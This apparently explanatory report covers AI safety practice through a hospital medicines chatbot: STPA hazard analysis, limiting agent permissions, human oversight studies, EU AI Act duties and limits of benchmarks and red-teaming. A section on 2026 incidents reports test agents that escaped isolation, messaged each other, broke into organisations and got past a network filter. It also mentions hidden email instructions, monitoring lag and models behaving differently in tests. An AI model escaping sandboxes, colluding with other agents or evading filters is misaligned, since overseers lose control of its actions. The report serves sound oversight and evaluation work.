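The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what each learns in return. The hospital's medicines committee decides which questions the chatbot may answer. The IT staff write this into the system prompt and connect the chatbot to the records. The chatbot advises the patient or passes the question on, the pharmacist phones the patient, and the patient decides what to take. The diagram also includes the developer, because it can replace the model.

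Every instruction in the diagram needs feedback, and drawing the diagram can reveal where feedback is missing. If the chatbot passes on only the questions where its confidence is low, nobody at the hospital will see the wrong answers it gives with high confidence. The committee could read reports every month and still believe the chatbot makes no such mistakes.

In the third stage, the analysts ask how each control action, meaning each instruction or decision in the diagram, could cause a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action. The table gives examples for two things the chatbot does.

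| Type | Answering a question about a dose | Passing a question to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| The action does not happen | A patient with epilepsy who has missed two tablets gets no answer and skips the next one too | A patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about taking ibuprofen, and no pharmacist hears of it |
| The action happens and causes a hazard | The answer gives the dose from before a doctor halved it | A patient whose tongue is swelling joins the pharmacist's queue when she needs an ambulance |
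| The timing or order is wrong | The answer arrives after the patient has taken a second tablet | The chatbot says that two medicines are safe together, and only then asks the pharmacist |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | A length limit cuts off instructions for coming off steroids after the first week | The request expires overnight before anyone has read it |

The analysts examine the other controllers, including the filter, in the same way. If a patient who wants to avoid an overdose asks how many tablets would be too many, the filter may block the question and cause H6.

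The last stage looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about. For example, the chatbot could give a patient the old dose in several ways. In one scenario, a family doctor halves the dose on Friday, but the hospital's records don't import the change until Monday. When the patient asks on Saturday how much to take, the chatbot reads the list correctly and gives the old dose. Every component has worked as designed. In another, the patient has kept the same chat open since Thursday, and the chatbot still uses the list it read then. In a third, the developer has updated the model, and the new version tends to lose track of the list in long conversations. The wrong answer is the same in all three scenarios, but each needs a different remedy.

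Analysts derive safety constraints by restating each hazard as something the system must prevent. For H2, the constraint is that the chatbot must not use an outdated list to advise on a dose. To meet it, the hospital could have the software reload the list before every answer about a dose, show the patient the list's date, and ask whether a doctor has changed anything since. If the patient says yes, the question would go to the pharmacist.

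Other constraints cover what must happen if the system enters the hazardous state anyway. If Monday's import shows that a patient received the old dose, a pharmacist must reach that patient before the next tablet is due. The hospital can do this without changing the model, but it needs a record of who got which answer, a working phone number, and someone assigned to call.

### Published analyses

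STPA has a modest record with AI so far. The most detailed recent analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), examines a typical leading AI company that lets a coding agent work on the company's software. Companies don't publish their internal arrangements, so the team inferred them from safety frameworks, system cards and laws, and applied STPA and two related methods.

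One of these methods checks whether a plan for a system is complete, and it produced about 50 findings. The documents named nobody to carry out four tasks, including reporting incidents and deciding to pause or restrict the agent. They named someone who could widen the agent's use but nobody who could narrow it. The check also found that monitoring ran 30 minutes behind the agent. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would complete 180 actions in that time, so even a correct instruction to stop would come too late.

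Carlucci and colleagues point out that the missing people may exist but the company may not have disclosed them. Their results are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of how any company works. They also say that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. The method records such judgements so that others can check them, but two hospitals with the same chatbot might still produce different lists of hazards.

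The amount of work is another obstacle, though sometimes a smaller one than people expect. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A small clinic, unlike Google, may have nobody to spare for this work.

A clinic might want to use a language model to do the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found that it had hazards of its own. For example, it could send out a report with unresolved errors or attribute results to the wrong version of the model. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. Such a tool may save a lot of work, but people still have to check its output.

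General-purpose models are the hardest case. The practitioners who spoke to Rismani and colleagues liked the structure of STPA but doubted it would work for a system with many uses or no defined use. The hospital could list its hazards because it knew its patients and what the chatbot was for. The developer of the underlying model would need a separate diagram for every product and country, and for uses nobody has thought of yet. When somebody asks a general chat service the same question about warfarin, the diagram includes no medication list or pharmacist.

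Developers can still analyse their own processes. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers a guideline for this, PHASE, which adapts STPA to both the development and the operation of an AI system. Developers can also tell deployers about known weaknesses and updates. But the deployer has to do most of the analysis of a particular use.

STPA also has limits that apply to any system. It gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to predict whether outdated lists or missed emergencies will injure more patients. Rismani and colleagues note that it also can't determine whether a technology is good for society. The published studies make a fair case that STPA finds hazards that tests of a model would miss, but they don't yet show that AI systems analysed this way cause fewer accidents.

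### When every sentence is acceptable

Suppose the hospital now turns its chatbot into an agent that can reorder medicines. A patient called Maria Lopez asks for more tablets, and the agent places the order for another patient with the same name. The agent's reply, "I've reordered your tablets", contains nothing to block, because the harm is in the order itself.

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, found this kind of error when they tested an assistant in business software. They ran 25 trials with some of the safety layers switched off and 25 with all of them on. With fewer layers, the assistant completed 17 tasks. The software's own permission checks stopped most of the unsafe actions, but two changes to the wrong record got through because the user was allowed to make them and the requests were correctly formed. The full system completed 23 tasks without an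 unsafe action. It caught such errors by asking the user which record they meant and having them confirm the change.

Sohail and Haider tested a system they had built themselves and ran only 25 trials, so the numbers deserve little weight. The type of error is plausible, though. Encouragingly, the assistant also did more with the safety layers on, apparently because specific error messages helped it correct its requests.

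*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests finding such hazards with STPA and then enforcing the constraints through information flow control, in which software labels data and applies fixed rules about where labelled data may go. The hospital could label the text of incoming emails as untrusted and block any order that depends on it. Hidden instructions in an email could then not trigger an order, however the model interpreted them. A system prompt cannot guarantee this. But the rule would still allow the order for the wrong Maria Lopez, because it checks where information comes from, not whether the order makes sense.

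### Restricting what an agent can do

In a companion report on agents, Casper and Mindermann set out ten principles for limiting the risks, drawn from developers' documents, research and official guidance in several countries. The best-established is least privilege, under which an agent has only the permissions that its current task requires. To reorder Maria Lopez's tablets, the hospital's agent needs to read one medication list and send one order. It doesn't need other patients' records or the power to change a dose. These permissions should end with the task, because an agent that keeps them will soon have far more access than any one task requires.

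Isolation limits the damage an agent can do if it misbehaves. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and networks. Both restrictions are necessary because an agent that can change system files may be able to give itself network access, and an agent with network access can send out any file it can read.

When a hospital finds a wrong order, it has to find out where the order came from. A traceable identity gives each agent its own identifier and credentials that expire and cannot be transferred. The agent also acts on the patient's behalf instead of logging in as the patient, so the records show which of them placed the order. Tracing becomes difficult when agents create helpers that exist for only a few seconds.

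Some actions should wait for a person's approval. Singapore's official guidance lists four kinds: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual actions, and any that the user has chosen to restrict. The hospital's system might place an order without approval if the pharmacy can still cancel it, but it should not give up a patient's place on a surgical waiting list without approval. The hospital has to require approval sparingly, because people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

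Finally, somebody must be able to interrupt the agent using controls beyond its reach, because an agent that has to carry out its own stop command may fail to do so. The controls should also allow milder steps, such as slowing the agent down or cutting it off from sensitive data, since staff may hesitate to shut down a service that hundreds of patients are using. Because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, some developers group its actions so they can reverse them together. Some effects can't be reversed, such as those of a tablet a patient has swallowed, which is a good reason to ask for approval before the agent acts.

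These principles are sensible, and most of them come from ordinary computer security. Casper and Mindermann call their findings exploratory. They mostly describe what companies say they do and don't measure how well it works. They also leave out agents that pursue the wrong goal while functioning as built. The problems they consider unsolved include groups of agents that affect one another and tools from outside suppliers.

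### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident so far took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, when groups of agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to exchange messages.

In STPA's terms, the real control structure contained a channel that the planned one lacked. Limiting each agent separately was not enough once the agents could share what they had found.

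Anthropic had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that Anthropic had misconfigured, the earliest in April. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Once somebody noticed, OpenAI was able to stop the training run.

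Several of these agents were taking part in hacking tests, so we can't infer much from these incidents about how often an ordinary agent would break out. They do show that isolation failed more than once at companies with large security teams. A hospital's agent would have no instruction to attack anything, but the hospital would have far fewer people to check that the agent can't get out of its sandbox.

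## Can human oversight catch what the safeguards miss?

People who review a language model's output catch some of the errors that filters let through, but they miss many others and also reject correct answers. In a 2026 study, doctors reached the right answer in only about a third of the cases where the model was wrong. Reviewers do better when they have few decisions to check and a reliable way to check them. European law will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but not before December 2027.

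### What the rules require

The European guidelines of 2019 call for human oversight, and NIST's Generative AI Profile lists over-reliance on AI among its risks, but both are voluntary. The EU AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

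- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

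The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. When certain high-risk systems make or support decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people.

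None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's medicines chatbot, if it counts as a high-risk medical device. A general chat service that someone uses at home to ask about medicines is usually not a high-risk system.

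A related duty, in force since February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they now only have to take measures to support such knowledge, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### What a reviewer needs

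Suppose the hospital has a pharmacist approve every dosing answer its chatbot gives. She can catch mistakes only if she has time, information, competence, authority and a reason to disagree.

If the chatbot writes 600 such answers during her eight-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each. Research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks of automated advice when they have a lot to attend to. A trial registration on MedPath, a clinical trials website, also lists time pressure and fatigue during long shifts among the factors that worsen automation bias.

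More time won't help if she sees only the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot used an outdated medication list, its answer looks fine, and she needs the current list to find the mistake. An explanation from the chatbot is a poor substitute for that list. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even with visual explanations, and another in which explanations containing errors made doctors agree more often with the diagnosis they were shown.

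As models improve, it becomes harder to find reviewers competent enough to check them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial with 50 doctors, found that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still be useful if she makes different mistakes, but when the two disagree, she will be wrong more often than the model.

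A reviewer's authority depends partly on how the software is designed. If she can approve an answer with one click but has to write a justification to block it, she will probably let some doubtful answers through. A manager who judges her by answers per hour also gives her a reason to approve everything, and if 2% of the answers are wrong, she will still be right 98% of the time.

The AI Act covers competence and authority directly, and information through the design of the system. It sets no minimum time per decision and doesn't specify how to reward reviewers who slow the process down.

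### Doctors with and without a model

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a tool that looks up and cites medical sources, run here on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

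The doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with the tool. The published counts imply that the tool was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors using it did worse than the tool would have done alone. The table, also calculated from those counts, shows where the doctors gained and lost.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
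|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Tool wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The doctors corrected 31 of the tool's 92 wrong answers but replaced 67 of its 644 right answers with wrong ones. If they had always known whether to trust the tool or themselves, they would have been right 94% of the time.

Besides trusting the tool too much, doctors sometimes trusted it too little. In 171 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and the tool was right, and in 61 of these the doctor's final answer was still wrong. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of the tool would probably increase that number.

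Citations strongly influenced whether the doctors believed the tool or themselves. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the tool, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been more plausible anyway. The result is still worrying because developers often add citations so that people can check an answer.

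Another trial tested how deliberately wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

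The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much worse the doctors did with flawed advice than they would have done alone. Some of the difference may come from the lack of good advice in those three cases, rather than from doctors being misled by the errors.

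Doctors seem to gain more from models now than they did in the early trials. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnoses. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ways for clinicians and AI to work together, with 70 clinicians taking part. According to *AI Consilium*'s summary, clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone.

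So a model can improve a doctor's performance even when the doctor does little to make the model's answers safer. But an accuracy score treats all mistakes alike, whereas a hospital might accept ten needless objections if the eleventh prevented a fatal overdose. The doctors in these experiments also worked on written cases and knew they were being studied, so they may well have been more alert than a tired pharmacist who hasn't seen an error for a week.

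### Improving the review

Some changes to what reviewers see can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how likely the recommendation was to be right. The score was based on ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

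The interval is wide, and because the doctors saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. Researchers also planted the errors. Three other models may easily spot a planted error but share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, since all four learned from much the same text. A green light beside a shared mistake could do more harm than no light. Even so, the trial is good evidence that design can improve how doctors rely on a model, particularly as all of them already had training in AI.

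A system can also make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. But many of the dermatology doctors gave up correct answers even though they had written them down beforehand. Answering first also eliminates most of the time the model was supposed to save, so it suits a few serious decisions better than 600 doses a day.

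The case for relying on training is weak. The 44 doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. There was no untrained comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have done even worse without the course. Deployers should train their reviewers but shouldn't assume that trained reviewers will catch the errors.

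A second reviewer would catch more errors and raise more false alarms. Take the rates from the dermatology study, where a doctor ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases where the tool was wrong and a wrong one in 10% of those where it was right. If two doctors judged independently, the chance that at least one of them was right when the tool was wrong would be

1 − (1 − 0.34)² ≈ 0.56.

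The chance that at least one doctor disputed a correct answer would also rise, from 10% to about 19%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some questions are hard for everyone and both doctors would see the same persuasive source. It would be smaller still if the second doctor knew that the first had approved.

When there is too much output for people to read, other models have to do some of the checking. The traffic light is a simple example. A hospital could also have a model compare every dose with the medication list and send only the mismatches to the pharmacist. Because she would then have to trust the checking model too, she should also review a random sample of the answers it passed. Casper and Mindermann warn of a similar problem at the leading developers, which increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so their staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

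### Who gets the blame?

If the pharmacist approves a wrong dose and a patient is injured, the log will show her name and the time of her click. The hospital can say it had a trained professional in place, and the developer can say its instructions called for human review. Critics of oversight rules fear that a person in her position will take the blame for a failure she had little chance of preventing.

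The rules can also give people too much confidence in human oversight. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on oversight without any evidence that it works.

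The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that awareness is difficult to enforce, and that the bias also comes from a system's design and the setting in which people use it, which the Act doesn't adequately address. The experiments support their criticism, since doctors with training in AI still followed bad advice and a change to the display helped.

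There is some evidence that human oversight can work when the reviewer can check each decision against something other than the model's own account. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined tissue images with and without help from an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 readings a pathologist made an error by adopting its wrong prediction, or about one for every ten wrong predictions. In the dermatology study, the tool's 92 wrong answers led doctors to abandon a correct answer 17 times, or almost one in five.

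The comparison is rough, since the pathology model classifies images and doesn't write text. But it makes sense that pathologists resisted its wrong answers better, because they could read the tissue image themselves and the model gave them no fluent argument for a wrong answer.

The hospital could give its pharmacist similar conditions by having software check routine doses, sending her perhaps 40 difficult questions a day, and showing her the current medication list beside each answer. The hospital has to choose those questions by the medicine and the patient's condition as well as by the chatbot's confidence, or she will never see the mistakes the chatbot makes with high confidence. Having a person approve an agent's irreversible actions works on the same principle.

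Article 14 of the AI Act also gives some support to this more limited role. It presents oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. A provider therefore can't justify an unreliable system by adding a reviewer. Whether courts would hold the pharmacist, the hospital or the developer liable is a separate question.

A deployer has to test its reviewers to find out whether they are effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the hospital has a trained pharmacist and a stop button, but it can't show how many wrong doses she catches. The hospital could measure this fairly cheaply by adding answers with known errors to her queue and ensuring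 that none can reach a patient. If she missed half of them, the hospital would know it needed to change the task and would have evidence that the fault was not simply hers.

### What ordinary users can do

Someone who asks a chatbot about medicines at home has no pharmacist to check the answer. The AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so nobody in the home has a duty to catch errors. The exemption is reasonable, because a parent with a sick child can't be expected to keep logs or study automation bias.

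Users can still check a dose against the package leaflet, open a cited source to see whether it supports the answer, and ask a pharmacist or doctor before doing anything dangerous or irreversible. Given the research on order, forming an opinion before asking also helps, at least on subjects they know something about. They can leave out personal details the question doesn't need and report bad answers to the provider.

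These habits work for facts that are easy to look up and important enough to check. Few people will check every answer, and the service would hardly be worth using if they had to. Users also can't see how often a model is wrong on a subject or whether an update has made it worse. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that users can't rely on their own sense of what sounds true either. The Columbia article suggests that laypeople may be at a particular disadvantage because they are more likely to adopt the model's explanation as their own, whereas a doctor uses it to test an opinion.

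It is least reasonable to expect people to check a chatbot's answers when they are very young, ill, in distress or emotionally dependent on it. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes leaves the checking to them without making it any easier. Developers and deployers can do much more, for instance by having the chatbot ask for a child's weight before giving a dose, link to the official leaflet when it gives one, and refer urgent cases to a person.

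## Can tests show that a model is safe enough?

Even a pharmacist can't tell how often a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong by reading one answer at a time. Finding out requires asking the model many questions and counting the errors. Such tests can show that a common kind of failure has become uncommon, but not that a one-in-a-million failure never happens. A service with a billion requests a day would produce a thousand such failures daily. The evidence is weaker still if real users ask different questions from the testers, or if the model behaves differently in tests.

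### Benchmarks, red teams and human trials

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In a red-team exercise, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, changing their approach when they fail. In a human trial, researchers give only some participants access to a model and compare what the two groups do or believe afterwards, as in the persuasion experiments.

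| Test | What it measures | What has to be true before the result applies to real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How often a fixed set of prompts draws a bad answer | The prompts resemble what users ask, and the scoring rule matches what people mean by harm |
| Red-team exercise | Which failures these testers could find with the time and access they had | Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers |
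| Human trial | How much difference the model makes to what people do | The participants and their task resemble the people and situation of concern |

Each type of test also needs enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that good results must also hold for items outside the test. Otherwise, a developer may have trained the model to pass the test without making it safer.

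Red-team results are especially easy to misread because testers often report them as a single attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken some uses of these rates to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. One team may count every attempt separately, while another counts an attack as successful if any of ten attempts works. If each attempt succeeded independently at the Gray Swan competition's average rate of 2.8%, the first team would report 2.8% and the second 25% for the same model. The rate also depends on which harmful goals the testers chose and who judged the answers, so a ranking of models based on different reports means very little.

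### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which, like safety, can't be observed directly. A safety test that counts refusals measures how readily a model refuses, so a chatbot that told every worried parent it couldn't help would get top marks.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains a standard check: tests of the same ability should largely agree, and tests of different abilities should not agree too closely. If two privacy tests rank models in opposite orders, at least one probably measures something else. If a privacy test ranks models in exactly the same order as a refusal test, it may measure only refusal.

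Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well published benchmarks deal with this. They began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords and a language model to narrow them down. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 articles that introduced a benchmark. For each article, they answered 21 questions about what the benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from it.

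Nearly every benchmark had a weakness. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any argument that their benchmark was valid.

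Many benchmarks also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. A hospital that tested its chatbot on pharmacy exam questions would have a similar problem. Exam questions are complete and correctly spelt, whereas a patient may write "can i take 2 of the white ones" and forget to mention her kidney disease.

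The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out many of the tests that developers run on their own models, and only 8.1% of its benchmarks concerned alignment. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture. Most of the review's eight recommendations require few resources. They include defining the phenomenon, sampling questions properly, checking whether the model has already seen them, and analysing its mistakes.

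Even the form of a question can change the result of a safety test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. A result in one format doesn't predict the size of the gap, so evaluators can't simply correct for it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites sycophancy tests by the UK AI Security Institute that found a 24-point gap between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts.

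A benchmark can also miss a change in behaviour, as OpenAI's tests did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed much the same.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

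Suppose the hospital's agent for reordering medicines completes a certain task correctly 80% of the time. Over five independent runs,

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.2^5 ≈ 99.97%

P(five successes) = 0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

A developer could truthfully report either figure. Patients care about the second, because they need the right tablets every month.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of difference for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, each five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

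From this they calculated twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For example, an agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task gets a consistency score of

(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds on all five attempts at a task, or fails on all five, scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds on four of the five scores 0.36. Giving a perfect score to an agent that always fails makes some sense, because a hospital can plan around a task that the agent never manages.

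Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Stated confidence moved closer to actual success rates, but on GAIA the newer models were no better at identifying their own wrong answers, which is the information a reviewer needs most.

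Rabanser and colleagues calculate a separate safety score,

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations,

and keep it out of the overall average so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for it. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with low severity (0.25) scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks with the highest severity (1). The hospital might accept the first agent if its violations were untidy records. It should reject the second if its violations were fatal doses. It therefore needs to see how often violations occur and how severe they are as two separate numbers.

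The most recent models broke rules much less often, and their violations were mostly of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. These results come from only two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each, and a language model judged the violations. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. With those tasks included, some agents looked overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

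### What a clean result proves

Developers naturally hope for a test with no failures at all. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failure in *n* tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The table applies this bound to a service with a billion requests a day.

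| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far lower, or zero. The bound also applies only to the kind of request tested. If all 10,000 test requests were harmful and one in a thousand real requests is harmful, the bound is 300 failures a day, not 300,000.

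Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Two models can therefore look equally safe in tests and differ greatly in use. If one fails once in 1,000 requests and the other once in 100,000, the worse model has a 61% chance of passing all 500 tests in a set of that size. At a billion requests a day, it would fail a million times a day and the better model 10,000 times.

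Benchmarks of ordinary size can give good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. Kaur calculates how far a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%, while one harmful answer among the 520 would raise it to about 61%. If the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is again half of it, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds of the higher rate.

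Testing each safeguard separately can get round this only if the safeguards fail independently. In that case, if three filters each pass 10,000 tests, multiplying the upper bounds on their failure rates gives a joint failure rate below 3 in 100 billion. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result that does not assume independence. Under that result, the three sets of tests together are no stronger evidence than 30,000 clean tests of the whole system, which give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

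The hospital can test its chatbot more easily than a general chat service can, because it gets fewer requests and knows what they are about. It could test the chatbot on 3,000 questions drawn at random from its patients' real questions. If a pharmacist found no dangerous answers, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of answers to such questions are dangerous. At 600 answers a shift, a rate just below that limit would still mean roughly one dangerous answer every two shifts. The result would also no longer apply once the developer changed the model.

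### When real use differs from the tests

The 3/n bound assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions users ask. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes how badly the bound can fail when a situation is rare in the tests but common in use.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10% of questions from people who write in a mixture of two languages. Such questions make up 0.1% of the tests but 5% of real use. Among 10,000 tests, about ten would be of this kind, and there is a 35% chance that the model answers all ten safely. If it makes no other mistakes, the developer would then report a failure rate below 0.03%. The real rate would be

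0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%,

or about 17 times the supposed upper bound.

More tests of the same kind would eventually reveal the problem but would still understate it. Testers would do better to divide the questions by language, subject and type of user and report a separate result for each group, though they can only do this for groups they have thought of. After release, the operator can compare real requests with the test questions and add any missing kinds, but this somewhat reduces users' privacy.

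### When someone searches for failures

The average failure rate on randomly sampled prompts is a poor measure of the danger from attackers, because they don't pick their prompts at random. If one prompt in ten million defeats a safeguard, ordinary users may hardly ever write it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day and share it with others.

Red-teamers also can't put an upper limit on what an attacker might achieve. If they get a model to give usable advice on an attack, a more skilled tester might still get something worse, so the worst behaviour found is only a lower bound on the worst possible. OpenAI tried to raise that lower bound for gpt-oss by training the model to be as dangerous as the company could make it, but the test couldn't rule out that someone else would make it more dangerous. Casper and Mindermann also report that current methods have persistent difficulty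 predicting worst-case risks.

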